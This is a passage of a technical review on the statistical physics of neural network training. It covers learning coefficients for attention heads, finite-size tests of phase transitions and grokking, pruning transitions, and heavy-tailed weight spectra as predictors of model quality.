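β is again an inverse temperature, and an added penalty keeps the samples close to w\*. For a minimum that curves upwards in all k directions, the average rise is k/(2nβ) if the penalty is weak, so the formula gives the correct value, k/2.

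*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) introduced two refinements of this coefficient. The weight-refined coefficient varies only the weights of one component, such as a head, and holds the others fixed. The data-refined coefficient measures the loss on a chosen type of data, such as computer code. Combining the two gives an estimate of how much information a head contains about code.

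### Sixteen heads in a small transformer

Wang and colleagues tracked a two-layer, attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer over 50,000 training steps on a large collection of text. To classify the heads without using the coefficient, they mean-ablated each one and found the 1,000 token predictions that worsened most. They then checked which pattern each of these predictions depended on and labelled the head by the most common pattern, even if it explained only a minority of cases. They also inspected examples by hand.

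This procedure identified two previous-token heads, one head that attends to the current token, two induction heads and eleven multigram heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, sometimes with gaps, such as "neither … nor". The heads' weight-refined coefficients were similar at first and then diverged. When an algorithm grouped the heads only by the shapes of their coefficient curves, the groups matched the behavioural types. In the second layer, heads with low coefficients tended to follow simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets, while heads with higher coefficients had memorised more multigrams.

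The two induction heads ended training with almost the same weight-refined coefficient, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised further. Ablation supported this, as the model's predictions that depended most on the head involved more punctuation and special characters. In-context learning also developed at different times for the two heads, so the induction heads did not form in a single event, even in this small model.

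Wang and colleagues also used the coefficients to identify what they call a multigram circuit. Partway through training, the first-layer multigram heads began to lose information about simple multigrams, although ablation showed that they still mattered for multigram prediction. The researchers suspected that these heads had started to supply information to second-layer multigram heads, which were taking on more complex patterns. For example, one second-layer head specialised in closing brackets. By the end of training, a first-layer head that had handled other multigrams after 8,500 steps was also important for brackets.

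They tested this idea with path patching, which changes the signal between chosen components and leaves other routes intact. When they replaced the first-layer multigram heads' contribution to the bracket head with an average, the model became worse at closing nested brackets, and this effect appeared at the stage of training they had predicted. The effect on brackets without nesting was small by the end of training.

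Composition scores measure how strongly a later head reads from the directions that an earlier head writes to. The scores between first-layer and second-layer multigram heads rose together during the same period. Path patching provides good causal evidence for the connection to the bracket head. The larger claim, that the multigram heads in both layers form one circuit, depends more on the composition scores, which do not measure causal effects.

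The researchers repeated parts of the study with other random starting weights, and repeated the induction circuit analysis on Pythia-70M, a somewhat larger language model. The coefficient helped them find a change in function that they could then confirm by intervention, but they did not use it to predict when a head would form.

### Local sampling and the Bayesian posterior

One objection to this method is that singular learning theory describes a Bayesian posterior, whereas researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling around the weights an optimiser reached. The objection applies both to the accuracy of the estimates and to their use as explanations.

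Wang and colleagues concede that the estimator assumes the network is at a local minimum of the expected loss, which is probably untrue in the middle of training. If the sampler reaches nearby points with lower loss, the estimate can be negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient. The estimate also depends on sampler settings such as temperature and step size. Nobody knows the true coefficient of a transformer, so the estimates cannot be checked directly.

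Wang and colleagues reply that the estimator is accurate in some networks where the true coefficient is known, and that in transformers they trust the order of the estimates more than their size. They also report that the coefficient outperformed measures based on the curvature of the loss. The estimates' agreement with ablation and path patching shows that they contain useful information about the heads. This agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates equal λ, because another measure of how sensitive the loss is to a head's weights might sort the heads similarly.

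A further reply is that degeneracy is a property of the loss around a given setting of the weights, however the network got there, and the posterior is used only to measure it. This justifies using the coefficient to describe a trained network. But the claim that training moved from one solution to another because their free energies crossed also requires the optimiser to behave at least roughly like a sampler from the posterior.

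Long, noisy training behaves like a physical system in thermal equilibrium, as in the theory of committee machines. But Lavie and colleagues point out that as the noise goes to zero, training becomes ordinary gradient descent with weight decay, which can stay in a local minimum forever. In the solvable models, the softmax copy heads and the heads of Catteau and colleagues reached the predicted minimum from random starts, but some linear copy heads and some of the heads in the experiments of Cui and colleagues did not. Theorists cannot calculate the best minimum for a language model, so they cannot tell which of these cases it resembles.

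### Susceptibilities

Research since 2025 has extended this approach from degeneracy to responses. In physics, a susceptibility is the change in some quantity per unit of a small outside influence, such as the magnetisation that a weak magnetic field produces. *Structural Inference* (2025) uses susceptibilities to interpret small language models. For a network, the influence can be a slight change in the mixture of training data. Suppose that a small fraction h of the data is replaced by code, on which the loss is L′ instead of L. For any quantity O that depends on the weights, the Gibbs distribution gives

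d⟨O⟩/dh = −nβ Cov(O, L′ − L)

at h = 0, where angle brackets denote an average over the posterior and Cov is the covariance under it. Researchers can therefore estimate the response from samples for the original data, without retraining the network. If O depends only on the weights of one head, the formula gives that head's response to the additional code.

Two papers from 2026 continue this research. *Towards Spectroscopy* examines clusters of susceptibilities in language models, and *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* addresses much larger networks. If the samples come only from the neighbourhood of a trained network, the formula gives the response of that neighbourhood. More code in the training data could also lead the optimiser to a different solution, which local samples would not reveal.

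## How to tell a phase transition from a fast change in training

A single steep training curve cannot establish a phase transition, even when the change looks like one, as the abrupt formation of an induction head does. Establishing a transition requires an order parameter, a control parameter, and evidence that the change sharpens as the system grows, at a rate that fits a theory of transitions. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) reports a continuous transition in the connectivity between neurons early in training, but the effect gradually diminishes in larger models, whereas a phase transition should become sharper.

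### Finite-size scaling

Finite-size scaling compares systems of different sizes to test whether a change sharpens as they grow. In an invented example, networks with 100, 400 and 1,600 hidden units learn from varying amounts of data, and the input dimension grows in proportion to the width. In the narrowest network, the order parameter rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as the sample ratio s goes from 1.8 to 2.2. With 400 units the same rise happens between 1.9 and 2.1, and with 1,600 units between 1.95 and 2.05. The range halves each time the width N quadruples. If we plot the order parameter against (s − 2)√N instead of s, the three curves collapse onto one, which reaches 0.1 at −2 and 0.9 at 2. An infinitely wide network would jump at s = 2. In a smooth crossover, the range would eventually stop narrowing as the networks grew.

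For a continuous transition, the general formula is

m = N^(−β/ν) f[(s − s_c) N^(1/ν)]

where m is the order parameter, s_c is the critical value and f is the same function for every size. The exponent ν determines how quickly the range narrows, and β determines how m grows just past the transition. (This β is unrelated to the inverse temperature.) The square-root growth of Δ in the soft committee machine corresponds to β = 1/2. The example above has ν = 2 and, for simplicity, β = 0. A collapse is strong evidence if theory gives the exponents in advance. If researchers fit s_c and both exponents to a narrow range of sizes, the curves can overlap without any transition.

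*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues against using width, depth or parameter count as the size variable, because changing them changes the model instead of enlarging the same type of system. In solvable models, the theory specifies which quantities have to grow together. If only the width grew, there would be fewer training examples per weight, and the control parameter would change along with the size.

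### Coexisting states and random seeds

Near a first-order transition, the free energies of the two states differ by roughly c(s − s_c), where c is a constant, so one state is exp[dc(s − s_c)] times as probable as the other. Both are likely only within a range of s that shrinks as 1/d. In that range, some training runs should end in the old state and others in the new one, with few in between, so a histogram of the order parameter across random seeds (different starting weights and data orders) should have two peaks.

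Another sign is hysteresis, in which the state depends on the direction of approach. In the five-unit committee of Oostwal and colleagues, a student can stay specialised or unspecialised over a range of βs/K, depending on how it started. *Concurrence of form and function in developing networks* (2017) describes a similar region in a model of brain development. Simulations that start with uneven connectivity end in a state that retains memories, whereas those that start with even connectivity end in noise.

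Two peaks in the distribution across runs are weaker evidence of a phase transition if the runs have not settled. If every run learns quickly but at a different time, a snapshot at a fixed step can show two peaks because some runs have changed and others have not. Using too few seeds can also hide a peak. If a tenth of runs have changed state, there is a 59% chance that a sample of five seeds will include none of them, but only a 0.5% chance with fifty.

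### Why training time is a doubtful control parameter

Training time is not a control parameter, because an experimenter cannot hold it fixed while the network settles. In Saad and Solla's two-unit student, the length of the plateau also depends on the learning rate and the starting weights, so the network and its task alone do not determine a critical time.

Even a change that gets sharper as networks grow may not be a phase transition if the horizontal axis is time. In the same student, more inputs lengthen the plateau, but the escape from it takes about as long as before. If we divide time by the length of the plateau, the fall in error looks steeper in larger networks, although nothing has crossed a threshold. The scale of the axis also affects how sudden a change looks. On an axis from step 1 to step 20,000, a change between steps 10,000 and 20,000 takes up half the width if the scale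 is linear, but only 7% if it is logarithmic.

A better experiment is to train each network until it settles and vary the amount of data or noise, rather than the training time. The distinction between a phase transition and a fast change matters for grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and generalises only much later, often suddenly. The standard task is addition modulo a prime p, where sums wrap round like hours on a clock.

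### Grokking as a first-order transition

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) derives a transition at equilibrium, with data, noise or width as the control parameter. The student has K S-shaped hidden units and trainable output weights. The target is z + ε(z³ − 3z), where z = w\*·x, x is the input and w\* is the teacher's weight vector. It combines a linear part, which is easy to learn, with a cubic part, which is hard.

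The order parameter is Φ, the inner product of one hidden unit's weights with w\*. When the network is wide and its output weights are small, each unit is affected by the others only through the average error that they leave. The probability of a value of Φ is then proportional to exp(−dS), with

S = Φ²/(2σ_w²) − (2u/π) q (b − 2cq)²

q = Φ²/(1 + 2σ_w² + 2Φ²)

u = n²σ_a²/(σ⁴dK)

Here n is the number of examples, σ² is the strength of the training noise, and σ_w² and σ_a² set the typical sizes of the incoming and output weights before any data. b and c measure how much of the linear and cubic parts the network has yet to learn. The first term of S is the penalty for aligning with the teacher, and the second is the improvement in fit.

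Rubin and colleagues set ε to −0.3, which makes c negative while b is positive. The bracket therefore grows with Φ, so the improvement in fit can match the penalty at moderate values of Φ, even though it is smaller than the penalty when alignment is slight. At u ≈ 30.2, the minima near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1 become as deep as the one at zero. More data or less noise raises u.

This gives three phases. At small u, every unit fluctuates around Φ = 0, although the network can already learn much of the linear part. Above the critical value, in the mixed phase, some units have aligned with the teacher and the rest have not. With still more data, all units align. The mixed phase exists because each unit that aligns reduces the remaining error, which reduces the benefit of aligning for the others. Rubin and colleagues compare the aligned units to droplets that form in a compressed vapour and relieve the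 pressure. The network's error therefore starts to fall at a definite point but does not have to jump, even though Φ takes clearly separate values in individual units.

To check the theory, they trained 200 networks with different seeds and training sets, starting from 700 hidden units, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. For these values, the formula gives u = 30.2 at σ² = 0.18. The cubic part of the output began to grow near that noise level, and the change became sharper as they enlarged the network, input and dataset together in the proportions the theory requires. Before the transition, the distribution of Φ also matched the prediction more closely at larger sizes. They estimate that an infinitely wide network without feature learning would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part.

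The evidence for modular addition is less direct. Rubin and colleagues solved the theory's equations for p = 401 and 1,000 hidden units, with an unusual extra weight penalty that simplified the calculation. In their solution, the mixed phase began at σ² ≈ 0.227 and ended at about 0.175, and over that range the error fell by 30%. They did not train networks to test these values, although the predicted weights agree with the cosine-shaped weights found in earlier experiments.

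The calculation also leaves out the delay that defines grokking. It replaces the training set with an average over all possible inputs, which removes the gap between training and test accuracy. Rubin and colleagues report that the gap appears with finite datasets, along with similar feature learning. They have good evidence for a transition in how hidden units represent the task, but the theory does not predict how many training steps a network needs to grok.

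### A finite-size test of grokking

Bi and colleagues looked for a transition in trained transformers. They kept the network fixed and varied the size of the task, set by a prime p, from 53 to 397. The control parameter was f, the fraction of the p² possible sums that were in the training set. For each combination of p and f, they trained 50 networks from different seeds and measured them late in training.

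Their order parameter is the logarithm of the ratio between the variance of the hidden activations in the five strongest directions and the variance in all the others. If five directions carry 90% of the variance, it is about 2.2, and at 99% it is about 4.6. It is an order parameter only in a loose sense, because it is not zero in either regime.

To locate the transition, they calculated a version of the Binder cumulant,

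U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²)

where the averages are over seeds. Any size-dependent factor that multiplies m cancels, so at a transition the curves of U for different sizes should cross at the same f. The crossings clustered around 0.39 in a coarse sweep and 0.42 in a finer sweep with larger primes. The peak variance between seeds also grew with p. A power law fitted this growth better than a curve that levels off, which is what a smooth crossover would produce.

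These results are good evidence that grokking on this task involves more than a fast change. However, the finer sweep covered only six primes, the comparison included only one levelling-off curve, and the attempted data collapse was unreliable. Training also ended after at most 40,000 steps, so some networks near the boundary may have needed more time.

Bi and colleagues could not tell whether the transition is continuous or first-order. At the two largest primes, U became negative, which can happen when a minority of runs have jumped. If a fraction r of runs have m = 1 and the rest have m = 0, U equals 1 − 1/(3r), which is negative when r is below a third. But the distribution over seeds had a single peak in every case they examined, which counts against two coexisting states.

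### Gradual circuits and the "dimensional" transition

Accuracy can also rise suddenly while the network itself changes gradually. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small transformer trained on modular addition and argued that a circuit for the general rule forms gradually while the network still relies on memorised answers. Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed that the general solution is more efficient than memorisation but slower to learn.

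For example, suppose the general circuit's strength grows steadily from 0 to 10 over 10,000 steps, and the network answers each test question correctly once the strength exceeds that question's threshold. If the thresholds follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.5, test accuracy jumps from 2% to 98% between steps 4,000 and 6,000, even though the circuit grows at the same rate throughout.

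This account is compatible with an equilibrium transition. Rubin and colleagues calculate which solution is most probable for a given amount of data, whereas the circuit account describes the path training takes. A network could build the general solution gradually during training and still settle on it only when the amount of data exceeds a sharp threshold.

In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Wang (2026) claims that a phase transition occurs during training. At intervals, Wang placed the network's parameters on an artificial graph and let unusually large gradients spill over to their neighbours in cascades, as in a model of earthquakes. The size of the largest cascade grows as the number of parameters to the power D. Across eight network sizes, from 81 to 2,001 parameters, D was 0.90 before the change in accuracy and 1.20 after it. Multiplying the number of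 parameters by ten therefore made the largest cascade about 8 times as large before the change and 16 times as large after it. Random gradients gave a D of about 1.

The eight network sizes can't be used to test whether the change becomes steeper with size, because each value of D is calculated from all eight networks together. D rises gradually with training time, the control parameter. The networks learned at different times, so part of that gradual rise may come from mixing networks that had already learned with networks that had not. When Wang split each run at its own moment of learning, the values of D before and after were clearly different, which shows that the gradients change.

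The networks trained on all four possible XOR inputs, which left no separate test set, so they did not grok in the usual sense. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) reports cascade measurements for addition modulo 59, where training and test accuracy separate. This addresses the problem with the task, but training time is still the control parameter.

### A claimed transition in a small language model

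Hong and Hong (2025) trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict characters in Shakespeare's works (*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*). They counted a generated word as correct if it occurred in the training text. Around steps 230 to 250, several measures changed together while the loss fell smoothly. For example, the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of distinct incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply.

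Hong and Hong also counted correct words in blocks of 21 words and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. This ratio, the index of dispersion, is 1 for a Poisson distribution, which describes rare, independent events. The index fell from about 1 to well below 1 for correct words and rose towards 1 for incorrect words. They interpret this swap as a reorganisation from random to regular word use.

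A simpler explanation is that correct words became more common. If each word is independently correct with probability q, the index is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. As q rises from 0.05 to 0.8, the index for correct words falls from 0.95 to 0.2, and the index for incorrect words rises from 0.05 to 0.8. The swap can therefore happen without any increase in regularity. This calculation does not explain the brief disturbances that Hong and Hong report around the transition.

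They interpret the temporary increase in incorrect words as a sign that the network was crossing a barrier between two states, as in a first-order phase transition. But a network that starts to attempt longer words has many more ways to misspell them, so the same peak could occur without a barrier.

Hong and Hong name several order parameters, but their control parameter is training time. With one model size and five seeds, they cannot show that the change sharpens as model size increases, and they could easily miss coexisting states. They leave finite-size scaling to future work. Their measurements support a fast change in the model's output early in training, but they are weak evidence for a phase transition.

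### Jumps that come from the score

Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that are absent in small language models and appear abruptly in larger ones. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit number and gets each digit right independently with probability q. If only a perfect answer counts, its score is q¹⁰. As q rises from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, the score rises from 0.1% to 11%, 35% and 90%. According to Hong and Hong's summary, Schaeffer and colleagues found mostly smooth improvement with continuous measures, though they accepted that some real discontinuities might exist.

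Hong and Hong respond that several continuous measures changed together in their model. But most of these measures depend on whether a word is correct, which requires every letter to be correct, so the original objection still applies to them. Bi and colleagues avoid the objection more successfully because their order parameter comes from hidden activations and does not depend on whether answers are right.

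Although a jump in accuracy is poor evidence for an abrupt change inside the network, a smooth score does not rule one out. In the example with many teacher units, the loss can follow a smooth power law while the network learns each unit in a jump.

Variation across seeds can also create a misleading threshold. Suppose the chance that a model acquires an ability during training rises steadily from 10% for small models to 90% for large ones. With one run at each of four sizes, a researcher might see two failures followed by two successes and conclude that there is a critical size. Many runs per size would show the gradual rise in probability, and a histogram of their scores would show that each trained model either has the ability or lacks it, which an average alone would hide.

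### Pruning, with an explicit control parameter

Pruning removes connections from a trained network, so researchers can set the control parameter directly. In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026) removed the weakest connections in 5,000 steps and retrained the network after each step. They tested a fully connected network and a convolutional network on images of handwritten digits and Japanese characters. They could remove up to 98% of the connections with little loss of performance, but the fully connected network's accuracy collapsed when roughly 1% remained.

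Pesce and colleagues fitted accuracy near the collapse with a power of p − p_c, where p is now the fraction of connections that remain and p_c is its critical value. They interpret the similar exponents as signs of a continuous transition, although one of the four cases was too noisy for a reliable fit. The study has clear control and order parameters, but it compares two architectures instead of enlarging one of them. A power-law fit to each network cannot show that the collapse would become perfectly sharp if the network were infinitely large.

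Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, tried to collapse the curves for different system sizes onto one. They switched off a fraction of the hidden units at random when testing a digit classifier, and used the number of training images, from 10,000 to 60,000, as the system size. For networks trained with a dropout rate of 0.1, the loss curves crossed where about 60% of the units were switched off. More training data lowered the loss below that point and raised it above. Curves that change order in this way have to cross somewhere, so the evidence for a transition is that they crossed at nearly the same place.

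The collapse was poor. The best fit had a reduced chi-squared of 26.6, where a good fit has a value of about 1, so the points typically lay about five error bars from the common curve. Pan and colleagues prefer a formula in which the critical range shrinks with the logarithm of the dataset size, as in the Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless transition of two-dimensional materials. But with their fitted exponent, that formula stretches the curve for 60,000 images by only 25% relative to the curve for 10,000. An ordinary power law with ν = 8, about the smallest value they found for it, gives the same stretch, so a sixfold range of dataset sizes is too narrow to distinguish the two.

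## Heavy-tailed weight spectra

Researchers can calculate a weight spectrum from one trained network without any data, whereas a finite-size test needs many networks of different sizes. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney argue that good training drives these spectra towards power laws, and that the density exponent α therefore indicates a model's quality. Large networks tend to have heavy-tailed spectra, but α has been a poor guide to quality in recent tests. The spectrum also describes a layer as a whole, so it cannot show what each unit does.

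### The spectrum of a random matrix

Suppose a layer connects 2,000 inputs to 1,000 units, so its weight matrix W has one row for each input and one column for each unit. The entries of WᵀW are the inner products between every pair of units' weight vectors, which are the unnormalised overlaps Q of the soft committee machine. The 1,000 eigenvalues of WᵀW show how the layer's total squared weight divides among 1,000 perpendicular directions.

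Before training, the entries of W are independent random numbers. Give them a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and divide WᵀW by the number of rows. Each unit's inner product with itself is then close to 1, and its inner product with any other unit is close to 0, so one might expect every eigenvalue to be close to 1. But there are almost half a million pairs of units, and their small chance overlaps add up. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, the eigenvalues of a large random matrix fill the interval from

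(1 − √c)² to (1 + √c)²

where c is the aspect ratio, the number of columns divided by the number of rows. Here c is 0.5, so the eigenvalues run from about 0.086 to 2.914. If the entries have variance σ², both edges are multiplied by σ². The entries need not be Gaussian, as long as very large ones are rare enough.

The upper edge is sharp, so an eigenvalue well beyond it is a sign of structure. In the spiked covariance model, the entries still look random, but their variance along one direction in the space of units is ℓ instead of 1. This spike affects the largest eigenvalue only if ℓ exceeds a threshold.

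The threshold in *Limits of spiked random matrices I* (2010) is 1 + √c, or about 1.71 in this example. Below it, the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge of the bulk, as it would if there were no signal.

Above the threshold, one eigenvalue separates from the bulk. *Spurious Information in Large Markets* (2026) gives its position as

λ = ℓ[1 + c/(ℓ − 1)]

A spike of 3 therefore appears at 3 × 1.25 = 3.75, because noise adds to the signal. At the threshold itself the formula gives 2.914, so the eigenvalue leaves the bulk without a jump. Its eigenvector also begins to align with the true direction. The squared overlap between the two is

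[1 − c/(ℓ − 1)²]/[1 + c/(ℓ − 1)]

which is zero at the threshold and 0.7 for a spike of 3.

This is a continuous transition, with ℓ as the control parameter and the overlap as the order parameter. Mathematicians call it the BBP transition after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who discovered it for complex-valued data, as *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) recounts. But it marks when a signal becomes visible in a spectrum, which need not be when a network learns something, because a network can have useful weights whose signal is too weak to leave the bulk.

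### Five phases and a collapse

Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, treated a trained weight matrix as the sum of random noise and a learned signal. They sorted spectra into "5+1 phases" according to how much the signal dominates:

- **Random-like:** the Marchenko–Pastur curve fits the whole spectrum.
- **Bleeding-out:** a few eigenvalues lie just beyond the upper edge.
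- **Bulk+spikes:** a few eigenvalues lie far beyond it, and the bulk still fits the curve.
- **Bulk-decay:** the edge blurs and the bulk trails off into a tail.
- **Heavy-tailed:** there is no identifiable edge, and a power law fits much of the spectrum.
- **Rank collapse:** many eigenvalues are close to zero and a few very large ones dominate. This is the "+1", a sign of excessive regularisation.

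LeNet5, a digit classifier from the 1990s that Martin and Mahoney retrained, was a clear case of bulk+spikes. One of its layers had a bulk that ended near 3.5 and spikes that reached almost 25. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had heavy-tailed spectra, with exponents between 2.25 and 3.02 in its three fully connected layers. Martin and Mahoney also fitted power laws to layers of many other image and language networks, and more than 80% of the exponents lay between 2 and 4.

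To produce the phases deliberately, Martin and Mahoney trained MiniAlexNet, a small image classifier, with batch sizes from 500 down to 2. The batch size is the number of examples the network averages over for each weight update. At 250 and above, the spectrum of the first fully connected layer was random-like. It reached bleeding-out at 100 and bulk+spikes at 32. The bulk decayed at smaller batch sizes, and at 2 the shape was consistent with the heavy-tailed phase. The next layer showed four of the five main phases. Rank collapse did not occur in this sequence, but they produced it separately with an extreme penalty on the weights.

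Test accuracy mostly improved as the batches became smaller, although it seems to have dipped at the smallest sizes. Martin and Mahoney conclude that small batches let training extract finer correlations from the data. The experiment shows that a training setting can change a spectrum's shape while the architecture and data stay the same. But batch size changes several things at once. Smaller batches make each update noisier, and a batch size of 2 gives 250 times as many updates per pass through the data as a batch size of 500.

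The phases classify spectra by shape, and Martin and Mahoney call them a "visual taxonomy". They did not derive the phases from a free energy, and in many cases they chose the edge of the bulk by eye. Only the step from random-like to bleeding-out corresponds to a known transition, the BBP transition. The other steps have no calculated critical value, and the spectra of MiniAlexNet changed continuously.

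### Possible origins of the tail

The simplest way to get a heavy-tailed spectrum is to fill a matrix with independent, heavy-tailed entries. Suppose the density of the entries falls off as x to the power −(1 + μ). A very large entry x contributes about x² to an eigenvalue, and the probability that x² exceeds λ falls off as λ to the power −μ/2. The density exponent of the spectrum is therefore

α = 1 + μ/2

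With μ = 3, for example, α is 2.5. The formula holds for μ below 4, above which the spectrum of a very large matrix follows the Marchenko–Pastur law. Martin and Mahoney used such matrices as a stand-in for strongly correlated weights, but caution that a heavy-tailed spectrum does not imply heavy-tailed entries.

Correlations between entries can produce a heavy-tailed spectrum even without very large entries. For example, let each row of W be Gaussian, with variances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on along 1,000 perpendicular directions, and let each direction spread evenly over all the units. Every entry then has the same Gaussian distribution, so a histogram of the entries shows a bell curve, but the spectrum has a heavy tail. Shuffling the entries distinguishes the two causes because it destroys the correlations, which removes this tail but not one caused by very large entries.

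Multiplicative noise in training is another candidate explanation. Near a minimum, each step of gradient descent multiplies a weight by a random factor, because each batch gives a different estimate of the curvature, and also adds a random amount. Suppose the factor is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The weight tends to shrink over many steps, since 0.5 × 1.5 is less than 1, but a run of 1.5s occasionally makes it very large. Harry Kesten showed in 1973 that such a process produces a power law, whose tail index μ is the exponent for which the average of the factor raised to μ equals 1. Here μ is 1, so a weight ten times as large is ten times as rare. This account fits the batch-size experiment, because small batches make the factor vary more.

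Kesten's mechanism, if it acts on individual weights, predicts weight matrices with heavy-tailed entries. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, report that modern trained weight matrices have heavy-tailed eigenvalues but not heavy-tailed entries. They base this on earlier surveys of published models, including language models, rather than on new measurements. If this holds generally, it rules out both independent heavy-tailed entries and Kesten's mechanism acting on individual weights as the source of the heavy-tailed spectrum. Multiplicative noise could still act directly on the eigenvalues, which Hodgkinson and colleagues regard as an open question.

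A heavy-tailed spectrum in a weight matrix with light-tailed entries suggests that the entries are correlated, but not why. The correlations may come from the data, since correlations within many datasets also have power-law spectra. If the data were the only source, networks with different architectures should have the same exponent when trained on the same dataset. In Martin and Mahoney's survey, the final layers of three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had exponents of 2.09 (VGG16), 3.02 (AlexNet) and 3.54 (ResNet-50). Some of this spread may come from the fits, but it suggests that the architecture or the training also matters.

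### The high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur ensemble

Hodgkinson and colleagues propose a family of random matrices in which heavy tails arise without heavy-tailed entries. They start from an idealised training process that minimises the average loss plus a penalty for moving away from the initial distribution of weights. The strength of the penalty is a temperature, so this is the same kind of trade-off as in a free energy. From it they derive an approximate distribution for M, the table of inner products between the network's internal responses to different training examples:

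q(M) ∝ (det M)^(−a) exp[−b tr(ΣM⁻¹)] π(M)

Here a and b are positive constants, Σ describes correlations in the training labels, and π is the distribution of M before training. The exponential makes very small eigenvalues of M unlikely, and the determinant does the same for very large ones.

The new ingredient is weak repulsion between eigenvalues. In a random 2 × 2 symmetric matrix, two eigenvalues coincide only if the diagonal entries are equal and the off-diagonal entry is zero. That takes two coincidences, so small gaps between eigenvalues are rare. In a diagonal matrix it takes only one, and the eigenvalues do not repel each other. More generally, the less freedom the eigenvectors have, the weaker the repulsion. Hodgkinson and colleagues represent this with a factor of

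|λᵢ − λⱼ|^(κ/N)

for every pair of the N eigenvalues. For a network with ten outputs and 1,000 training examples, N is 10,000. Then κ is 10,000 if the matrix has no special structure, about 100 if its eigenvectors factorise into an output part and an example part, about 9 if it consists of separate 10 × 10 blocks, and 0 if it is diagonal. "High temperature" refers to this weak repulsion and not to noisy training.

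When κ is very large, the inverse of M follows the Marchenko–Pastur law. When κ stays finite as N grows, the spectrum of M has a power-law tail with exponent

α = 1 + (κ/2)(1/γ − 1)

where γ, between 0 and 1, plays the role of an aspect ratio. This assumes that the labels add no heavy tail of their own. With γ = 0.5, α is 4 for κ = 6 and 2 for κ = 2, so more structure gives a heavier tail.

The weights of the final layer behave more like the inverse of M, because fitting the labels takes large weights where the internal responses are weak. Their spectrum has a power law with an exponential cut-off. If the mean eigenvalue is 1, the density at a large value x is proportional to

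x^[(κ/2)(1/γ + 1) − 1] exp[−κx/(2γ)]

On logarithmic axes, this is a curve that steepens steadily. For γ = 0.5 and κ = 0.1, its slope matches an exponent of 2 at about 12 times the mean eigenvalue and an exponent of 4 at about 32 times the mean. A power-law fit to part of such a spectrum could give a typical α even though no single exponent describes the tail.

Hodgkinson and colleagues show that the ensemble, with added spikes where necessary, reproduces the shapes of the 5+1 phases as κ falls. This improves on a purely visual classification because it derives the tails from stated assumptions. But they find κ by fitting it to a spectrum, and they call it premature to link their parameters to how well a network generalises. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, found an excellent fit for a network trained on randomly permuted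 labels. That network had no real task structure to learn, so a good fit is not evidence that a network has learned any.

Martin and Hinrichs connect the tail to generalisation differently in *SETOL* (2025), a semi-empirical theory that takes some of its quantities from measured spectra instead of deriving them. The theory predicts that models improve as α falls from 6 towards a critical value of 2, below which a layer should have difficulty learning more. The paper links this boundary to infinite variance, but for a density exponent the variance already becomes infinite at 3. At 2 the mean becomes infinite as well, so in a finite layer a few eigenvalues would account for much of the total squared weight. The theory also assumes that the part of a layer responsible for generalisation lies in the tail, so it is not independent evidence that the tail matters.

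### Does the exponent track model quality?

The early evidence came from surveys of published models. In 2021, Martin, Peng and Mahoney compared spectra with reported test accuracies and found strong correlations within families of related image classifiers. One of their most successful measures was α̂, which is α multiplied by the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue. Because α̂ combines the shape of the spectrum with its scale, its success does not show that the shape matters.

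Martin and Mahoney separated the two that year, using models from a contest on predicting generalisation. They found a Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Shape measures such as α predicted accuracy well among networks of the same depth but could fail when networks of different depths were pooled. Scale measures did well on the pooled data but could fail within a given depth. The trend in α can reverse if, for example, deeper networks are more accurate and have larger exponents, while the more accurate networks at each depth have smaller ones.

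Wilson and colleagues repeated the comparison on a wider range of image classifiers. The table gives their rank correlations with accuracy on ImageNet. A value of −1 means that ranking the models by score exactly reverses their ranking by accuracy. If smaller exponents mean better models, the values for α should be negative.

| Measure | Models from the 2021 survey | Current models | Models with dropout | Vision transformers |
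|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent α | 0.54 | 0.58 | −0.08 | 0.77 |
| α̂ | −0.87 | 0.53 | −0.45 | 0.07 |
| Sum of eigenvalues | −0.88 | 0.54 | −0.42 | 0.17 |
| Largest eigenvalue | −0.89 | 0.35 | −0.66 | −0.31 |
| Free energy of final layer | 0.48 | −0.71 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

For the models in the 2021 survey, α̂ did no better than the sum of the eigenvalues, which is the total squared weight and requires no power-law fit. The correlation for the exponent alone had the wrong sign. For current models that use neither dropout nor a transformer architecture, the correlations for all of the older measures had the wrong sign. Even among the ResNets, the correlation for total squared weight changed from −1.00, a perfect ranking, to 0.50 with the newer weights. Wilson and colleagues suggest that developers have since tuned the training of these models so finely that the old relationship no longer holds.

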